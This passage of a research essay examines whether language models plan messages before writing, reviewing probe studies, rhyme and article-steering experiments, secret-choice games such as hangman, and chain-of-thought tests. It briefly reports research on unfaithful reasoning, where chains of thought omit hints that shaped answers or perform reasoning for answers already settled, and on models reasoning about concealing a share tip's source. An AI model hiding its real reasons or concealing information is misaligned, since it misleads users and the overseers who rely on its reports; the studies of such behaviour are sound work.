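They also used their probe to predict the animal at different points in the response. It did well at the start, worse in the middle and better again just before the animal appeared. They interpreted this as the model planning, then writing word by word, then returning to the plan. But they had trained the probe on the prompt, and the network might store the same information differently once it is writing, which could explain the drop. The late rise could happen without a plan, since a word like "chatty" already narrows the choice of animal. *Large Language Models Can Take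 False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (2026) describes a similar rise in two models that generated random samples. Their activations predicted future tokens better as more of their own output accumulated.

### The next paragraph

Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025), in *ParaScopes*, tried to recover the coming text itself, one paragraph at a time. They had Llama-3.2-3B, a small model, write up to a million texts, and saved its activations at the line breaks between paragraphs. They then trained a linear map from these activations to a vector that a separate program could turn into sentences. They used another language model to judge how closely these sentences matched the paragraph Llama had written.

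The reconstruction was on a related subject or closer in 76 per cent of cases, compared with 4 per cent for text that Llama wrote from a blank prompt. But only 3 per cent of reconstructions shared details with some supporting facts. Pochinkov and colleagues also moved the activations at the line break into an empty prompt and let Llama continue. The resulting text matched the subject less often, in 43 per cent of cases, but matched such details more often, in 15 per cent. When Llama saw the first five tokens of the real paragraph instead, it matched such details in 17 per cent of cases.

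Paragraphs in the same article usually share a subject, so the 76 per cent could reflect the article's subject rather than what the next paragraph would say. A further test makes this less likely. The team had another model, Gemma-2-9B, write texts that changed subject at a paragraph break, for instance from blockchain to ancient Mayan architecture. They took the activations at each token, let the model continue from them in an empty prompt, and measured how similar the continuation was to the second paragraph, with identical texts scoring 1. The average score over 20 pairs of subjects was 0.12 before the break, 0.48 at the break and 0.65 just after it.

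The new subject thus became prominent only when the model reached the line break. Levelt's speaker also settles her message one portion at a time, but her message contains a proposition, while the model's state at the line break mostly seems to contain a subject. Pochinkov and colleagues tried to recover an outline of the whole response from the activations just after the prompt. They got a moderate match in subject 54 per cent of the time and recovered even minimal details only 24 per cent of the time. Llama-3.2-3B may not plan at that scale, or it may store its plans in a form that a linear map can't decode.

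### Predictable without a plan

Hanna and Ameisen object to treating any of this as planning. They imagine a model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict from the model's activations at "6" that it will write "20" seven numbers later. But the model only has to add two each time, so it needn't represent 20 until shortly before writing it. The activations carry information about the later number only because the present number determines it.

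Comparing a probe with a good predictor that sees only the text partly answers this. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) makes this comparison for events in stories. In four models, activations predicted the attributes of the next event better than the text did, by 0.04 to 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. The advantage was mostly limited to the next event, although probes also predicted later events better than chance. Even this small advantage might mean only that a language model extracts more information from the story so far than the predictor does.

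A probe can also find information that the model never uses. Hanna and Ameisen repeated the animal test and got similar results on Llama-3 8B, the model that both teams studied. The probe scored 0.6 to 0.7, compared with about 0.25 for random guessing among four animals. They then replaced the activations at the end of one prompt, at every layer, with those from the end of another prompt that led to a different animal. If the choice of animal depended on those activations, the model should have switched to the other prompt's animal. In every model they tried, this happened less than 10 per cent of the time, and usually the original animal did not change.

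This is strong evidence against a decision stored only at the end of the prompt, but the model could still have drawn on activations from the rest of the prompt. Ma and Rui found a similar mismatch in rhyming verse. In several large models, probes could predict the coming rhyme from activations at a line break, but replacing those activations changed the rhyme in only one of the models.

### A yes or a no

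The features so far have been words, subjects and lengths, none of which is a claim. A message has to differ from its own denial, and the nearest thing to a test of this concerns questions with yes-or-no answers. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) sets out a way to read the answer before a model has written any of its reasoning. The method averages the activations at the last token of the prompt over all the questions that the model goes on to answer "yes", does the same for "no", and subtracts:

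w = μ(yes) − μ(no)

The probe then measures how closely the activations for a new question point in the direction w. The prompts offer "yes" and "no" as options A and B in random order, so the probe can't succeed by detecting which letter the model will write.

Probes can predict a model's coming answer from its activations very well. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) summarises a study in which, on most tasks, a probe given one case of each answer ranked them correctly more than nine times in ten. Pushing the activations towards the opposite answer changed the model's answer in over half of cases, so the model was evidently using something in them. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) found they could predict from activations whether a model would call an outside tool, sometimes before it had written any reasoning. Steering the activations reversed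 between 7 and 79 per cent of these decisions, depending on the model and the test.

A model's early activations don't always contain its eventual answer. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave models twelve kinds of task. One task was to decide whether a digit occurs an even or an odd number of times in a list. A probe that predicted the answer from the model's activations stayed near 50 per cent accuracy while the model counted, and passed 90 per cent only after it had counted the last digit. This makes sense because counting a long list takes more steps than the network's layers can carry out. On easier questions, early activations gave a rough indication of the answer.

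A probe may also pick out an option that the model is only about to mention, which could easily be mistaken for its decision. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) describes a test with four-option questions on a model with seven billion weights. A quarter of the way through the reasoning, the probe identified the final answer 29 per cent of the time, compared with 27 per cent for always guessing the most common letter. Just before the model first mentioned an option it did not finally choose, the probe picked out that option 79 per cent of the time and the final answer only 30 per cent.

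Even when the probe finds the final answer, it uses the same direction w for every question. This direction separates "yes" from "no" but does not identify the claim the model is about to affirm, which the network would have to get from its representation of the question. The direction might also track how plausible a claim seems rather than whether the model is about to assert it.

Researchers have recently built natural language autoencoders, which describe activations in whole sentences, but these descriptions may not show what a state contains. An autoencoder of this kind uses two modified copies of a model, one to describe an activation in English and one to rebuild the activation from the description. If it described the state at a question mark as "about to say that Madrid is the capital of Spain", the state would seem to contain a message. But *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify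 Without Explaining* (2026) points out that training rewards descriptions from which the second copy can rebuild the activation, whether or not their meaning matches what the activation represents. According to *From Correlation to Cause* (2026), the descriptions also make false claims about the text the model has read, and further training does not make these rarer.

The evidence is therefore strongest for a subject, weaker for particular words, and weakest for a proposition. Probes can usually read particular words only a few tokens ahead, and no study discussed here recovered a whole claim from activations precisely enough to distinguish "Mary kisses John" from "John kisses Mary". These tests don't refute premise 3 for an answer of several sentences. The premise is harder to defend when a user asks whether Madrid is the capital of Spain, because "yes" is a complete answer, and a model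 that already has and uses a state for "yes" has little left to prepare.

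## Experiments that change a planned word

A probe can't show whether a model uses the information the probe finds, so several teams have changed models' activations and observed how the text changed. Rhyming couplets suit these experiments because the first line restricts how the second can end but leaves its earlier words open. If a model chooses a rhyme early, that choice can affect the whole second line.

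### The rabbit couplet

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked it to complete the rhyming couplet. The model wrote, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers had expected it to write most of the line without considering how to end it, and then pick a word that rhymed with "grab it" and suited a story about a carrot.

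To trace where "rabbit" came from, the team trained a second network to represent the model's activations as a combination of features. A feature is a pattern that tends to appear with one recognisable thing, such as a sound, a word or the end of a line. The network had about 30 million features, but only a small number were active at any one time.

Some of the features that led to "rabbit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The end of "grab it" activated features for its sound, which in turn activated features for two candidate words, "rabbit" and "habit". The "rabbit" features later made the model more likely to end the line with that word.

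This account came from a simplified copy of the model, so the team checked it on the model itself. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, the model wrote lines such as "His hunger was a powerful habit". When they suppressed the features for both candidate words there and activated a "green" feature from another poem, the model became likely to end the line with "green", which doesn't rhyme. The same change at other tokens had no effect on the last word.

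The words leading up to the rhyme changed too. In the original line, the "rabbit" features helped produce "like", because comparing the man's hunger to a rabbit is one way to end the line with that word. The line that ended in "habit" didn't need a comparison and didn't contain one.

The team then injected "rabbit" and "green" into 25 other randomly chosen poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word 70 per cent of the time. One poem began "The silver moon casts its gentle light," and without an injection, the model ended the second line with "night". With "green" injected, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green." With "rabbit" injected, it wrote that the moon lit the path of "a lone white rabbit". Other lines were clumsier, such as one about a bot named Claude "who tried to be helpful and green".

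The 70 per cent figure measures how often the model could write towards a word the team had chosen, not how often it chooses one itself. The team found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined. The team may have missed some, or the model may sometimes improvise.

A year later, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) returned to the same couplet with Claude Opus 4.6, a far more capable model. A natural language autoencoder described the model's activations at the line break, and its description mentioned both "rabbit" and "habit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description. They then converted the original and edited descriptions back into activations and added the difference to the model's activations at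 the line break. One resulting line was "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse".

The change worked about half the time, and "mouse" and "house" were about equally common as endings. Some lines were odd, such as one that ended "a mouse in a house of a cat". Since such descriptions can be false, the changed endings are better evidence than the description itself. But the team altered a whole group of associated words at once, so it is hard to say that they replaced one planned word with another.

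### Two requirements for a plan

Hanna and Ameisen drew on the rabbit experiment to define planning, and they call an internal state a plan only if it does two things. In forward planning, the state causes the model to produce a particular word or concept later than the next token. In backward planning, the same state also causes the model to produce earlier words that prepare for that word or concept.

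The second part rules out a model that only looks up an answer early. In "The capital of Spain is Madrid", removing a state that represents "Madrid" at the word "Spain" may stop the model from writing "Madrid" two tokens later. That would count as forward planning, but the state probably did not help produce "is".

Backward planning also comes closest to the guidance that McDowell's account of intention would require of a model.

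### Choosing "an" for an accountant

Backward planning can be as short as a single word. A model that continues "Someone who handles financial records is" has to choose between "a" and "an" before it names the profession, and the right choice depends on the name. Hanna and Ameisen tested this on five models of different sizes from Alibaba's Qwen-3 family, using 458 descriptions of professions and objects, 105 of which required "an".

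They found features with transcoders, which are small networks that imitate one block of the model's computation:

z = f(Eh + b)

h′ = Dz + c

Here h is the set of activations entering the block, and h′ approximates what the block adds. The list z gives the strength of every feature, and nearly all of its entries are zero. Training determines the values of E, D, b and c. To change the strengths from z to z\*, the researchers add D(z\* − z) to the block's output. If the "accountant" feature has a strength of 2, switching it off subtracts twice its column of D, and multiplying its strength by five adds eight times that column.

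In the 14-billion-weight model, features for accountants were active at the word "is". They activated features that favour words beginning with "acc", and these in turn activated features that favour "an". The model then wrote "an". The smaller models had parts of the same mechanism:

| Qwen-3 model (billions of weights) | Wrote "an" where it belonged | Features for the planned word, where "an" belonged |
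|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 1.7 | Never | Few |
| 4 and 8 | Sometimes, and more often in the larger model | Many when the model was right, far fewer when it was wrong |
| 14 | More than 80% of the time | Many, whether it was right or wrong |

Switching off the features for the planned word made the models less likely to choose "an" correctly. When a model had wrongly given "a" a higher probability than "an", multiplying the features by five made "an" much more likely, even in the models with 4 and 8 billion weights. Multiplying the same number of randomly chosen features did not help. These changes had little effect where "a" was correct. Since "a" is more common, a model can write it by default and needs information about the upcoming noun only when the default is wrong.

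The "accountant" feature might raise the probability of "an" directly, simply because the two are associated. To test this, Hanna and Ameisen changed that feature while holding all the others fixed. The effect was much weaker than when the other features could change too, so most of the original effect seems to pass through the features that favour "an".

A second test makes it less plausible that a model treats "an accountant" as one long word and writes "an" only as the start of it. The models had to complete a passage like "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", where the verb depends on a number that comes after it. A model is unlikely to store "is 1" as a single word, yet the models with 8 and 14 billion weights always wrote "is" when one animal remained, and they too had features for the coming number that influenced the verb. The smallest models could do the subtraction but did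 not use the result in time to choose the verb, so they wrote things like "there are 1 dog".

Results in other languages were mixed. In Spanish, the article depends on whether the noun that follows is masculine or feminine, and no model chose the feminine article correctly more than about 60 per cent of the time. The models had few features for the planned noun, and changing those features had little effect. Chinese puts a measure word between a number and a noun, like "head" in "four head of cattle". In ten Chinese sentences, the team replaced the features for one planned noun with those for another. The smallest model switched to the expected measure word about 20 per cent of the time and the largest about 52 per cent.

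### Rhymes in open models

Outside researchers can't repeat the rabbit experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, because Anthropic has not published its weights. Several teams have therefore looked for similar plans in models that anyone can download.

Hanna and Ameisen gave Qwen-3 models 985 first lines of couplets. The model with 14 billion weights rhymed about 60 per cent of the time, but it began most second lines without preparing for the rhyme. Later in the line, features that mark its approaching end made the model retrieve the rhyme sound from the first line.

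When the team replaced that sound at the end of the first line with another, the two largest models used the new rhyme about 40 per cent of the time. This is forward planning, since the change came many words before the rhyme. To test for backward planning, the team removed the last word from both the original second line and the new one, then had the model fill the gap while still steering it towards the new rhyme. The model was no more likely to produce the new rhyme after the new wording than after the original, so the new wording apparently did not prepare for that rhyme.

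Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, reached a more positive conclusion from 23 models with between 1 and 32 billion weights. They skipped the search for features and simply compared average activations. To steer a model from rhymes with "wing" to rhymes with "night", they used

s = 1.5 × (μ(night) − μ(wing))

where each μ is the average activation at the end of first lines with that rhyme. They added s at just one token, either the last word of the first line or the line break after it.

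Given the line "Whispers of freedom found in a bird's wing", a Gemma 2 model with nine billion weights wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing" without steering and "Soaring above bathed in a golden light" with it. When the team steered at the last word, most models produced the new rhyme about as often as they normally rhymed correctly. The exceptions were the models that rhymed worst without steering.

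Maar and colleagues tested backward planning differently. They deleted the first line and the last word of the second, stopped steering, and asked the model to complete what remained. If the model completes "And stood for years, enduring every" with "trick" more often than chance would predict, those words have made the rhyme more likely. All 23 models beat chance, and lines written under steering led to the new rhyme nearly as often as ordinary lines led to theirs.

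Ma and Rui, whose probes could read a coming rhyme at the line break in several large models, also tested where a change would alter it. They ran a model on two versions of a first line, such as one ending in "fright" and one ending in "fear". They then copied activations from the second run into the first, at every layer of a single token. The model was to complete a second line that began "and hoped that", and in one successful case it wrote "and hoped that someone would appear". They used five pairs of lines and took 20 samples for each. The table gives the share of samples that switched to the other rhyme:

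| Model | Change at the last word of the first line | Change at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

In the larger Gemma model, attention carries information about the rhyme from the last word to the line break at around layer 30 of 62. Copying the output of five attention heads, the units that fetch information from earlier tokens, changed the rhyme in 57 per cent of samples. Copying everything at the best single layer changed it in 63 per cent. These percentages are rough because there were so few pairs of lines, but the contrast with the other models is clear.

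In *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (2026), Jacopin tested two small models, Gemma 2 with two billion weights and Llama 3.2 with one billion. The last line of one poem had to rhyme with "about". Jacopin suppressed features for that sound and injected "around" at each token in turn. Gemma gave "around" a probability of about 5 in 100 million for interventions at nearly every token, but 46 per cent when the intervention was at the last token, immediately before the rhyme word. The last token was also the most effective place to intervene in 70 per cent of 136 combinations of poem and injected rhyme.

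Jacopin first presented this as a replication of the rabbit experiment, but added a correction in July 2026 saying that changes at the line break have no effect in these models. The models may select a rhyme only when it is the next word to write, which is not planning by Hanna and Ameisen's definition. The "early commitment" Jacopin describes happens between layers at the last token before the rhyme, not several words ahead. Later layers do not reverse the selection made in earlier ones.

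### Why the studies disagree

The disagreement about the line break comes from differences between the models. Ma and Rui tested three model families with one method and found an effect in only one model. They saw the same pattern when they repeated the test on the largest model of each family, using steering similar to that of Maar and colleagues. Maar and colleagues likewise found strong effects at the line break only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B.

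Size alone can't explain the effect, since Llama with 70 billion weights doesn't show it and Gemma 2 with nine billion does. Tokenization may contribute, but it isn't enough either. Qwen and Llama treat a comma and a line break as a single token while Gemma keeps them apart, yet changes at the line break do nothing in the smaller Gemma 3 models, which also keep them apart. It is unclear what in the models' design or training makes the difference.

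The disagreement about how small a model can be and still plan is mostly about definitions. Maar and colleagues conclude that even models with one billion weights plan, while Hanna and Ameisen find reliable planning only at 14 billion, and then only on simple tasks. Maar and colleagues' definition of forward planning requires a state that encodes some property of a later word, such as its rhyming sound. But any model that has processed "fright" will have a state that encodes its sound. Replacing that state with the one for "fear" is much like giving the model a different first line, so a different rhyme shows only that the model retains the sound it has to match.

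A person asked to rhyme with "fright" also remembers the sound before choosing a word, but that doesn't mean they had already planned to write "night". The rabbit experiment is stronger evidence of a plan because the model had a state for a particular word that wasn't in the text. Maar and colleagues found less evidence of such a state in two Gemma models. They gave the models a first line ending in "tight" and tried to steer them between "light" and "night". Steering changed the probability of the intended word by at most 20 percentage points in the 9-billion-weight model and 50 in the 27-billion-weight model.

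The two teams' tests of backward planning also measure different things. Hanna and Ameisen kept steering the model while it filled the gap. If the steering was already pushing the model towards the new rhyme, any help from the wording might have been hard to detect. Maar and colleagues removed both the steering and the first line, so only the wording could lead to the rhyme. Their test is more sensitive, but a model can pass it by preparing for the rhyme only in the last few words before it. For example, "The day and the" leads easily to "night" even if the rest of the line had nothing to do with the rhyme.

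Measurements inside the models suggest that much of the preparation happens late in the line. In Gemma 2, Maar and colleagues found two attention heads that attend to the end of the first line throughout the second. In four examples, copying these heads' output from a steered run reproduced 59 to 93 per cent of the steering's effect on the next word. But the heads usually made a difference only towards the end of the line. Hanna and Ameisen found something similar in some couplets by their largest model, where a feature for "night" was active before the model wrote "in the night". The two teams may therefore be describing the same few words of preparation, which one team counts as backward planning and the other considers too little to count.

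### From a planned word to a planned message

The rabbit experiment is direct evidence against LeCun's claim that language models produce one word after another without planning. It's weaker evidence against the premise that a model has no explicit representation of its whole message before it starts (premise 3 of the argument from the missing message), because "rabbit" is not a message. At the line break, the second line could still have compared the man to a rabbit, or said that he was chasing one or owned one.

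The order is also nearly the reverse of the order in Levelt's model of speech, where a speaker decides what to say and then finds words for it. Here the sound of "grab it" suggested "rabbit", and "rabbit" led to the comparison. Two candidate words were active at once, and when the researchers suppressed one, the other took its place. This is closer to Dennett's account, in which available words compete and help determine what the speaker says. But people who write light verse often work this way too, so the order may have more to do with rhyming than with language models.

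The features seem to represent more than a string of letters. The Anthropic team counted a line ending "like a timid hare" among its successes for "rabbit". In another experiment, the team asked the same model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. They replaced features for "small" with features for "hot" taken from an English prompt, and the model gave the opposite of "hot" in all three languages. A state like this is a better candidate for part of a message than one tied to a single token. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could still ask what connects it with actual rabbits or heat.

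Such a feature is also not a plan by itself. Hanna and Ameisen report that the features for a planned word just represent that word, and they can also be active when the model is processing text about accountants and the context gives no reason to mention one. In the terms philosophers use for mental sentences, nothing about the feature itself puts it in the "intention box". The "rabbit" feature was a plan because its activity at the line break changed both the ending of the next line and the words that led there.

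The accountant sentence is closer to a planned message because the prompt already supplies most of the claim, "Someone who handles financial records is", and the single word "accountant" completes it. But a model would also need an "accountant" feature to write that such a person is not an accountant. None of these teams tested whether the planned state differs between a claim and its denial, as it would have to if it represented a whole proposition.

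### Rhyme and ordinary prose

Couplets are unusual because the position and sound of an important word are known in advance. Most prose has no such word, so results on rhyme may not apply to it.

Hanna and Ameisen tried to produce planning in prose by taking features for particular words from their couplets and boosting them in the openings of children's stories. Boosting the "night" feature changed one continuation from "She saw a cat and started to follow it" to "She saw a cat in the night". With "dream" boosted, a boy "had a recurring dream". The team looked for continuations that contained the boosted word, stayed coherent and changed the preceding words to suit it. Even in the model with 14 billion weights, only about 10 per cent did all three, and the words leading up to the boosted word were usually a short stock phrase.

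Short answers to questions gave better results. Maar and colleagues wrote questions whose answers were nouns such as "elephant" and "whale". They averaged the activations for each noun near the end of the question and steered from one average towards the other. In all 23 models, this changed the article as well as the answer, so steering from "elephant" towards "whale" made "a" more common and "an" less common. Steering still failed fairly often when a question strongly suggested one noun, perhaps because the information about the answer was spread over several tokens and the team steered at only one.

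They also tested whether steering changes the answer or only the word before it. They told a Gemma 3 model with 27 billion weights that there were seven keys and four were lost, and asked how many were left. It normally answers "Now there are 3". When they steered it towards an answer of one, it wrote "is" 93 per cent of the time and "1" 58 per cent of the time. When they left the activations alone and wrote "is" for the model, it never continued with "1". So the steering must have affected the number directly, not just through the verb. But this question was unusually favourable, and over all the test questions where the right answer was three, steering produced "1" only 9 per cent of the time.

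The attention heads that carried the rhyme did little when the model answered a question, and other heads mattered more. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that models learn to plan for one kind of problem at a time. Choosing between "a" and "an" comes up constantly in ordinary text, so even a small improvement is worth learning, whereas couplets are rare. A small model may therefore have room to learn to plan for the right article but not for a rhyme.

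If that is right, we can't infer from whether a model plans rhymes whether it plans other things, such as its explanations. Larger models have room for more planning skills, and reinforcement learning may reward kinds of preparation that couplets don't test. The open models in these experiments had at most 70 billion weights, and the one experiment on a leading model of 2026 used the same couplet about a carrot.

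## Whether a model holds on to a message it has not written

In the couplet about the carrot, the features for "rabbit" mattered only until the end of the next line. A speaker's intention often has to last much longer. Bratman argued that an intention also commits the speaker, so she stops weighing the alternatives. To test a language model for commitment, researchers can ask it to choose something, have it keep the choice out of the text for a while, and then check whether it still holds that choice.

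### Twenty questions

In the game of twenty questions, one player thinks of an object and the other tries to identify it by asking yes-or-no questions. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes a game in which a person asks ChatGPT to think of the object. When the person gives up and asks what it was, ChatGPT names something that fits all its answers. But if the person regenerates that reply, ChatGPT sometimes names a different object that also fits.

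Generating the reply again is like rewinding a person to the moment before she reveals the object she chose. If she had been thinking of a teapot, she would say "a teapot" every time. Shanahan and colleagues concluded that the model never picks an object. All the objects that fit its answers so far remain possible, and each new answer rules some out.

They gave no counts, but a later experiment measured the effect. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, showed ten numbered options to two recent open models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6, and told them to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". When Shkolnikov later asked which option they had chosen, their answers were spread across all ten.

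The models could not have made a different hidden choice in each run. Every run had the same text up to "DONE", and the same text produces the same activations. Randomness enters only when the program samples a token, and here the instructions allowed only "DONE". A person can silently pick an option at random, but a language model can pick at random only by writing tokens. It could still record a pick without revealing it, and Shanahan and colleagues suggest using a monologue hidden from the user or a code in the visible conversation.

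The models reliably kept a choice that was in the text. When Shkolnikov wrote "Your secret choice for this game is index 8" into the conversation, the models later gave that option a probability of about 99.9 per cent. When the program drew an option and added it to the text, the models' later preference matched it about 99 per cent of the time.

A model could also keep an unwritten choice if it made the same one in every run. The activations after "DONE" might always favour option 7 strongly enough to control the later answer. That evidently didn't happen in these two models, but most messages are more like a consistent choice than a random pick. When a model is asked for Spain's capital, the question and its weights already favour Madrid.

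*LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues, 2026) claims to prove that a model that sees only the conversation can't both keep its word secret and answer consistently, but the proof only rules out a word that varies from game to game while the conversation stays the same. Suppose the player has uncovered "_a_e", so that the word could be "cake" or "game", and now guesses "k". The right reply depends on the word, but the conversation so far is the same either way, so the model has the same probabilities for its reply. This argument overlooks a program that always chooses "cake", which could keep its word secret and still answer consistently.

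Their experiment is more informative. They stopped each game after four turns and continued it in several separate copies. In one copy they asked the model to reveal its word, and in the others they asked whether the word was a particular candidate that fitted the game so far. To pass, a model had to confirm the word it had revealed and reject the others, without having given the word away earlier. Each model played 50 games under each condition:

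| Model | Sees only the conversation | Also keeps its earlier reasoning | Also keeps a short private note |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 2% | 94% | 76% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 12% | 82% | 98% |
| Qwen3 32B | 4% | 94% | 92% |
| Qwen3 235B | 12% | 98% | 100% |

All four models write out reasoning before they reply, but Baldelli and colleagues report that standard chat programs delete this reasoning between turns. A model may therefore choose "cake" in its reasoning and have no record of the choice one turn later. Baldelli and colleagues found the same failure in ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, running on models from late 2025.

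Keeping the reasoning did not always help much. In a second game, the model played a patient with a secret illness for a medical student to diagnose. The pass rate rose from 2 to 66 per cent for the smallest model, but only from 12 to 16 per cent for Qwen3 32B, which tended to reveal the illness.

### Ten questions about one number

Suppose someone asks a model to think of a whole number from 1 to 10, and the model replies that it has one. In ten separate continuations of the conversation, the person then asks whether the number is 1, whether it is 2, and so on up to 10. If the model holds exactly one number, chosen before the question, and answers honestly, it says yes to each question exactly as often as it holds that number. So

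P(yes to 1) + … + P(yes to 10) = P(number is 1) + … + P(number is 10) = 1

A person who picks 7 in 60 per cent of games and 3 in the rest would say yes 60 per cent of the time when asked if the number is 7, yes 40 per cent of the time when asked if it is 3, and no when asked about any other number.

In *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025) asked 17 models from 2024 and 2025 each question 200 times. The sum was below 0.05 for eleven of them, meaning they denied nearly every number. It was 0.64 for DeepSeek-R1 and 1.20 for the largest Llama 3.1 model. The smallest Llama, at 0.98, and one version of GPT-4o, at 1.09, came closest to one.

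A sum near zero shows that the model's answers aren't based on a single held number. The model may still have held a number without using it to answer. Huang and colleagues suggest that the models tend to say "no" because they judge how likely a guess is to be right, and any one guess has only a one-in-ten chance.

A sum of one is even less conclusive. A model that said yes at random one time in ten, whatever the question, would score exactly one for numbers from 1 to 10. The GPT-4o version that scored 1.09 for that range scored 2.18 for numbers from 1 to 3, so on average it said yes to more than two of the three. It scored 0.08 for numbers from 1 to 20, so its score for 1 to 10 was evidently close to one by coincidence.

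The same data allow a stricter test. The conversation before the question was the same in every trial, so a number held in the activations would also have been the same, and all the yes answers should have gone to it. GPT-4o said yes to 7 in about 61 per cent of trials, to 6 in 20 per cent and to 8 in 13 per cent. At a temperature of 0.1, the figure for 7 rose to 90 per cent, which looks more like a held number. But people asked to pick a number also favour 7, and a model that held no number but rated 7 as the most likely choice would give the same answers.

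Huang and colleagues also looked for contradictions in long games, asking up to 250 questions such as whether the secret object was heavier than an elephant. GPT-4o finished only 13.5 per cent of games without contradicting itself, which they took as evidence that it had no object in mind. But when they told it its object at every step, it still finished only 21 per cent without a contradiction, so most of the contradictions must have some other cause.

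Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, asked about the secret more directly. A model had to choose one of ten numbers or objects and answer another model's questions about it. After each turn, they copied the conversation, asked in the copy which item the model had chosen, and continued the original without the question. The number that GPT-4o named changed on 43 per cent of turns, and the object on 23 per cent. Its answer changed at least once in every game, even at temperature zero.

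They describe this as drift in the model's internal beliefs, but Shkolnikov objects that a belief can drift only if it already existed. The side question adds new text, and the answer shows what the model favours after reading it. In Shkolnikov's own version of the test, the models kept changing the option they named when they had only been told to choose, but almost never did so when the text contained the choice. A model without a fixed number also cannot avoid some changes. If it favours 73 but has just answered that the number is below 50, it has to name a different number.

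Training can make such answers steadier. Luo and colleagues trained a Qwen 2.5 model to keep its probabilities close to those it gave when they first asked. Its number then changed on 14 per cent of turns, down from 37 per cent.

### Random draws and contradictory answers

Hattiangadi and Schoubye see the random draw as evidence that a model lacks intentions. When Sita tells someone how to get to New York University, she can choose among many wordings, but they all express the same proposition. At any temperature above zero, however, an early draw can change the content of a model's answer as well as its wording, so the model may contradict itself when asked the same question again.

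They compare Sita's possible sentences with a model's possible tokens, some of which mean nothing by themselves. The first sound Sita makes also means nothing by itself, so it is fairer to compare whole answers and ask whether they differ in wording or in what they claim.

Suppose a model answers the question about Spain's capital 100 times. It writes "Madrid" 50 times, "The capital of Spain is Madrid" 30 times and "It's Madrid" 20 times. The uncertainty in each respect is

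H = −Σ p log₂ p

where p is the share of answers of each kind. This gives about 1.5 bits for the wording and zero for the claim. Now suppose the model reveals a secret number 100 times, always in the form "The number was 4", and names each number from 1 to 10 equally often. Apart from the number, the wording doesn't vary at all, but the claim has an uncertainty of 3.3 bits. The model resembles Sita in the first case, and the objection applies only to the second.

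Real models produce both patterns. Shkolnikov's models varied the claim when nothing had settled which option was theirs, and hardly varied it when something had. In another test, Shkolnikov gave them a factual record, such as an equipment log with seven warnings, and asked whether it contained more than five. Ordinary sampling settings, which discard very unlikely tokens, made the false answer impossible in about three-quarters of Gemma's 480 cases and more than nine-tenths of Qwen's. Where the false answer remained possible, the models gave it in about one draw in five.

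The model gave some of these false answers even though it had assigned the true answer a higher probability. These cases are like the quiz contestant's "rats", where the speaker had the right word but said the wrong one. Other contradictions probably do show that the model hadn't settled on an answer. But a person who doesn't know the capital of Bhutan might also guess differently on different days, and we wouldn't conclude that she never means anything when she talks about capitals.

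The objection also gives too much weight to temperature, which doesn't affect the activations at the question mark. If those activations contain a message at a temperature of zero, when the same question gets the same answer each time, they also contain it at 0.7. A higher temperature only means that the message controls the words less reliably.

### A chain of thought as the message

The Hangman results suggest that letting a model write a message is a simple way to give it one in advance. Models that produce a chain of thought often write one. In one of Shkolnikov's tests, the models reasoned about whether to conceal the source of a share tip, and about 87 per cent of the chains of thought stated the answer before the model gave it.

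Chains of thought are less reliable about the reasons for an answer. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports a test of 12 models on questions that contained a hint. Of the 10,276 responses that the hint influenced, 69.7 per cent acknowledged it in the chain of thought. The rate ranged from 39.7 per cent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for a version of DeepSeek-V3.2. Another language model judged the responses, and a different way of judging gave 97.6 per cent for the same DeepSeek model. Davidson holds that an intentional act needs a reason that caused it, so an unmentioned hint would matter to him. It matters less to whether the model had a message. A guide who corrects a tourist to show off doesn't mention her motive, but she still has something to say.

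A written message also has to affect the answer, which researchers can check by altering the chain of thought. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* reports this test on five small models and four kinds of yes-or-no question. Replacing the reasoning with an ellipsis changed at most a fifth of the answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. Replacing it with flawed reasoning that pointed to the opposite answer often had a larger effect. This changed more than half of each model's answers when the question was whether a sentence contained an anachronism.

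So these models often didn't need their reasoning to reach an answer, but they tended to follow it when it was there. A sentence in the chain of thought can therefore work as a message even if the model would have given the same answer without it. The reasoning contributed more on logic puzzles, where it raised the accuracy of one Gemma 2 model from 65 to 90 per cent.

Larger models show a similar difference between easy and hard questions. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tried to predict the final answers of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B from part of their reasoning. They used a probe, cut the reasoning short to force an immediate answer, and had another language model read the reasoning so far. On a test that mostly requires recalling facts, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from the beginning, while the models were still writing as if they were working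 out the answer. The other language model could tell what the answer would be only much later.

On graduate-level science questions, all three methods began near chance and improved gradually. For DeepSeek-R1, the probe and the reader improved almost together, which suggests that the answer formed as the model wrote. For GPT-OSS, the gap between the probe and the reader was larger. Which questions are hard also depends on the model. The probe could generally read the answer earlier in larger DeepSeek models.

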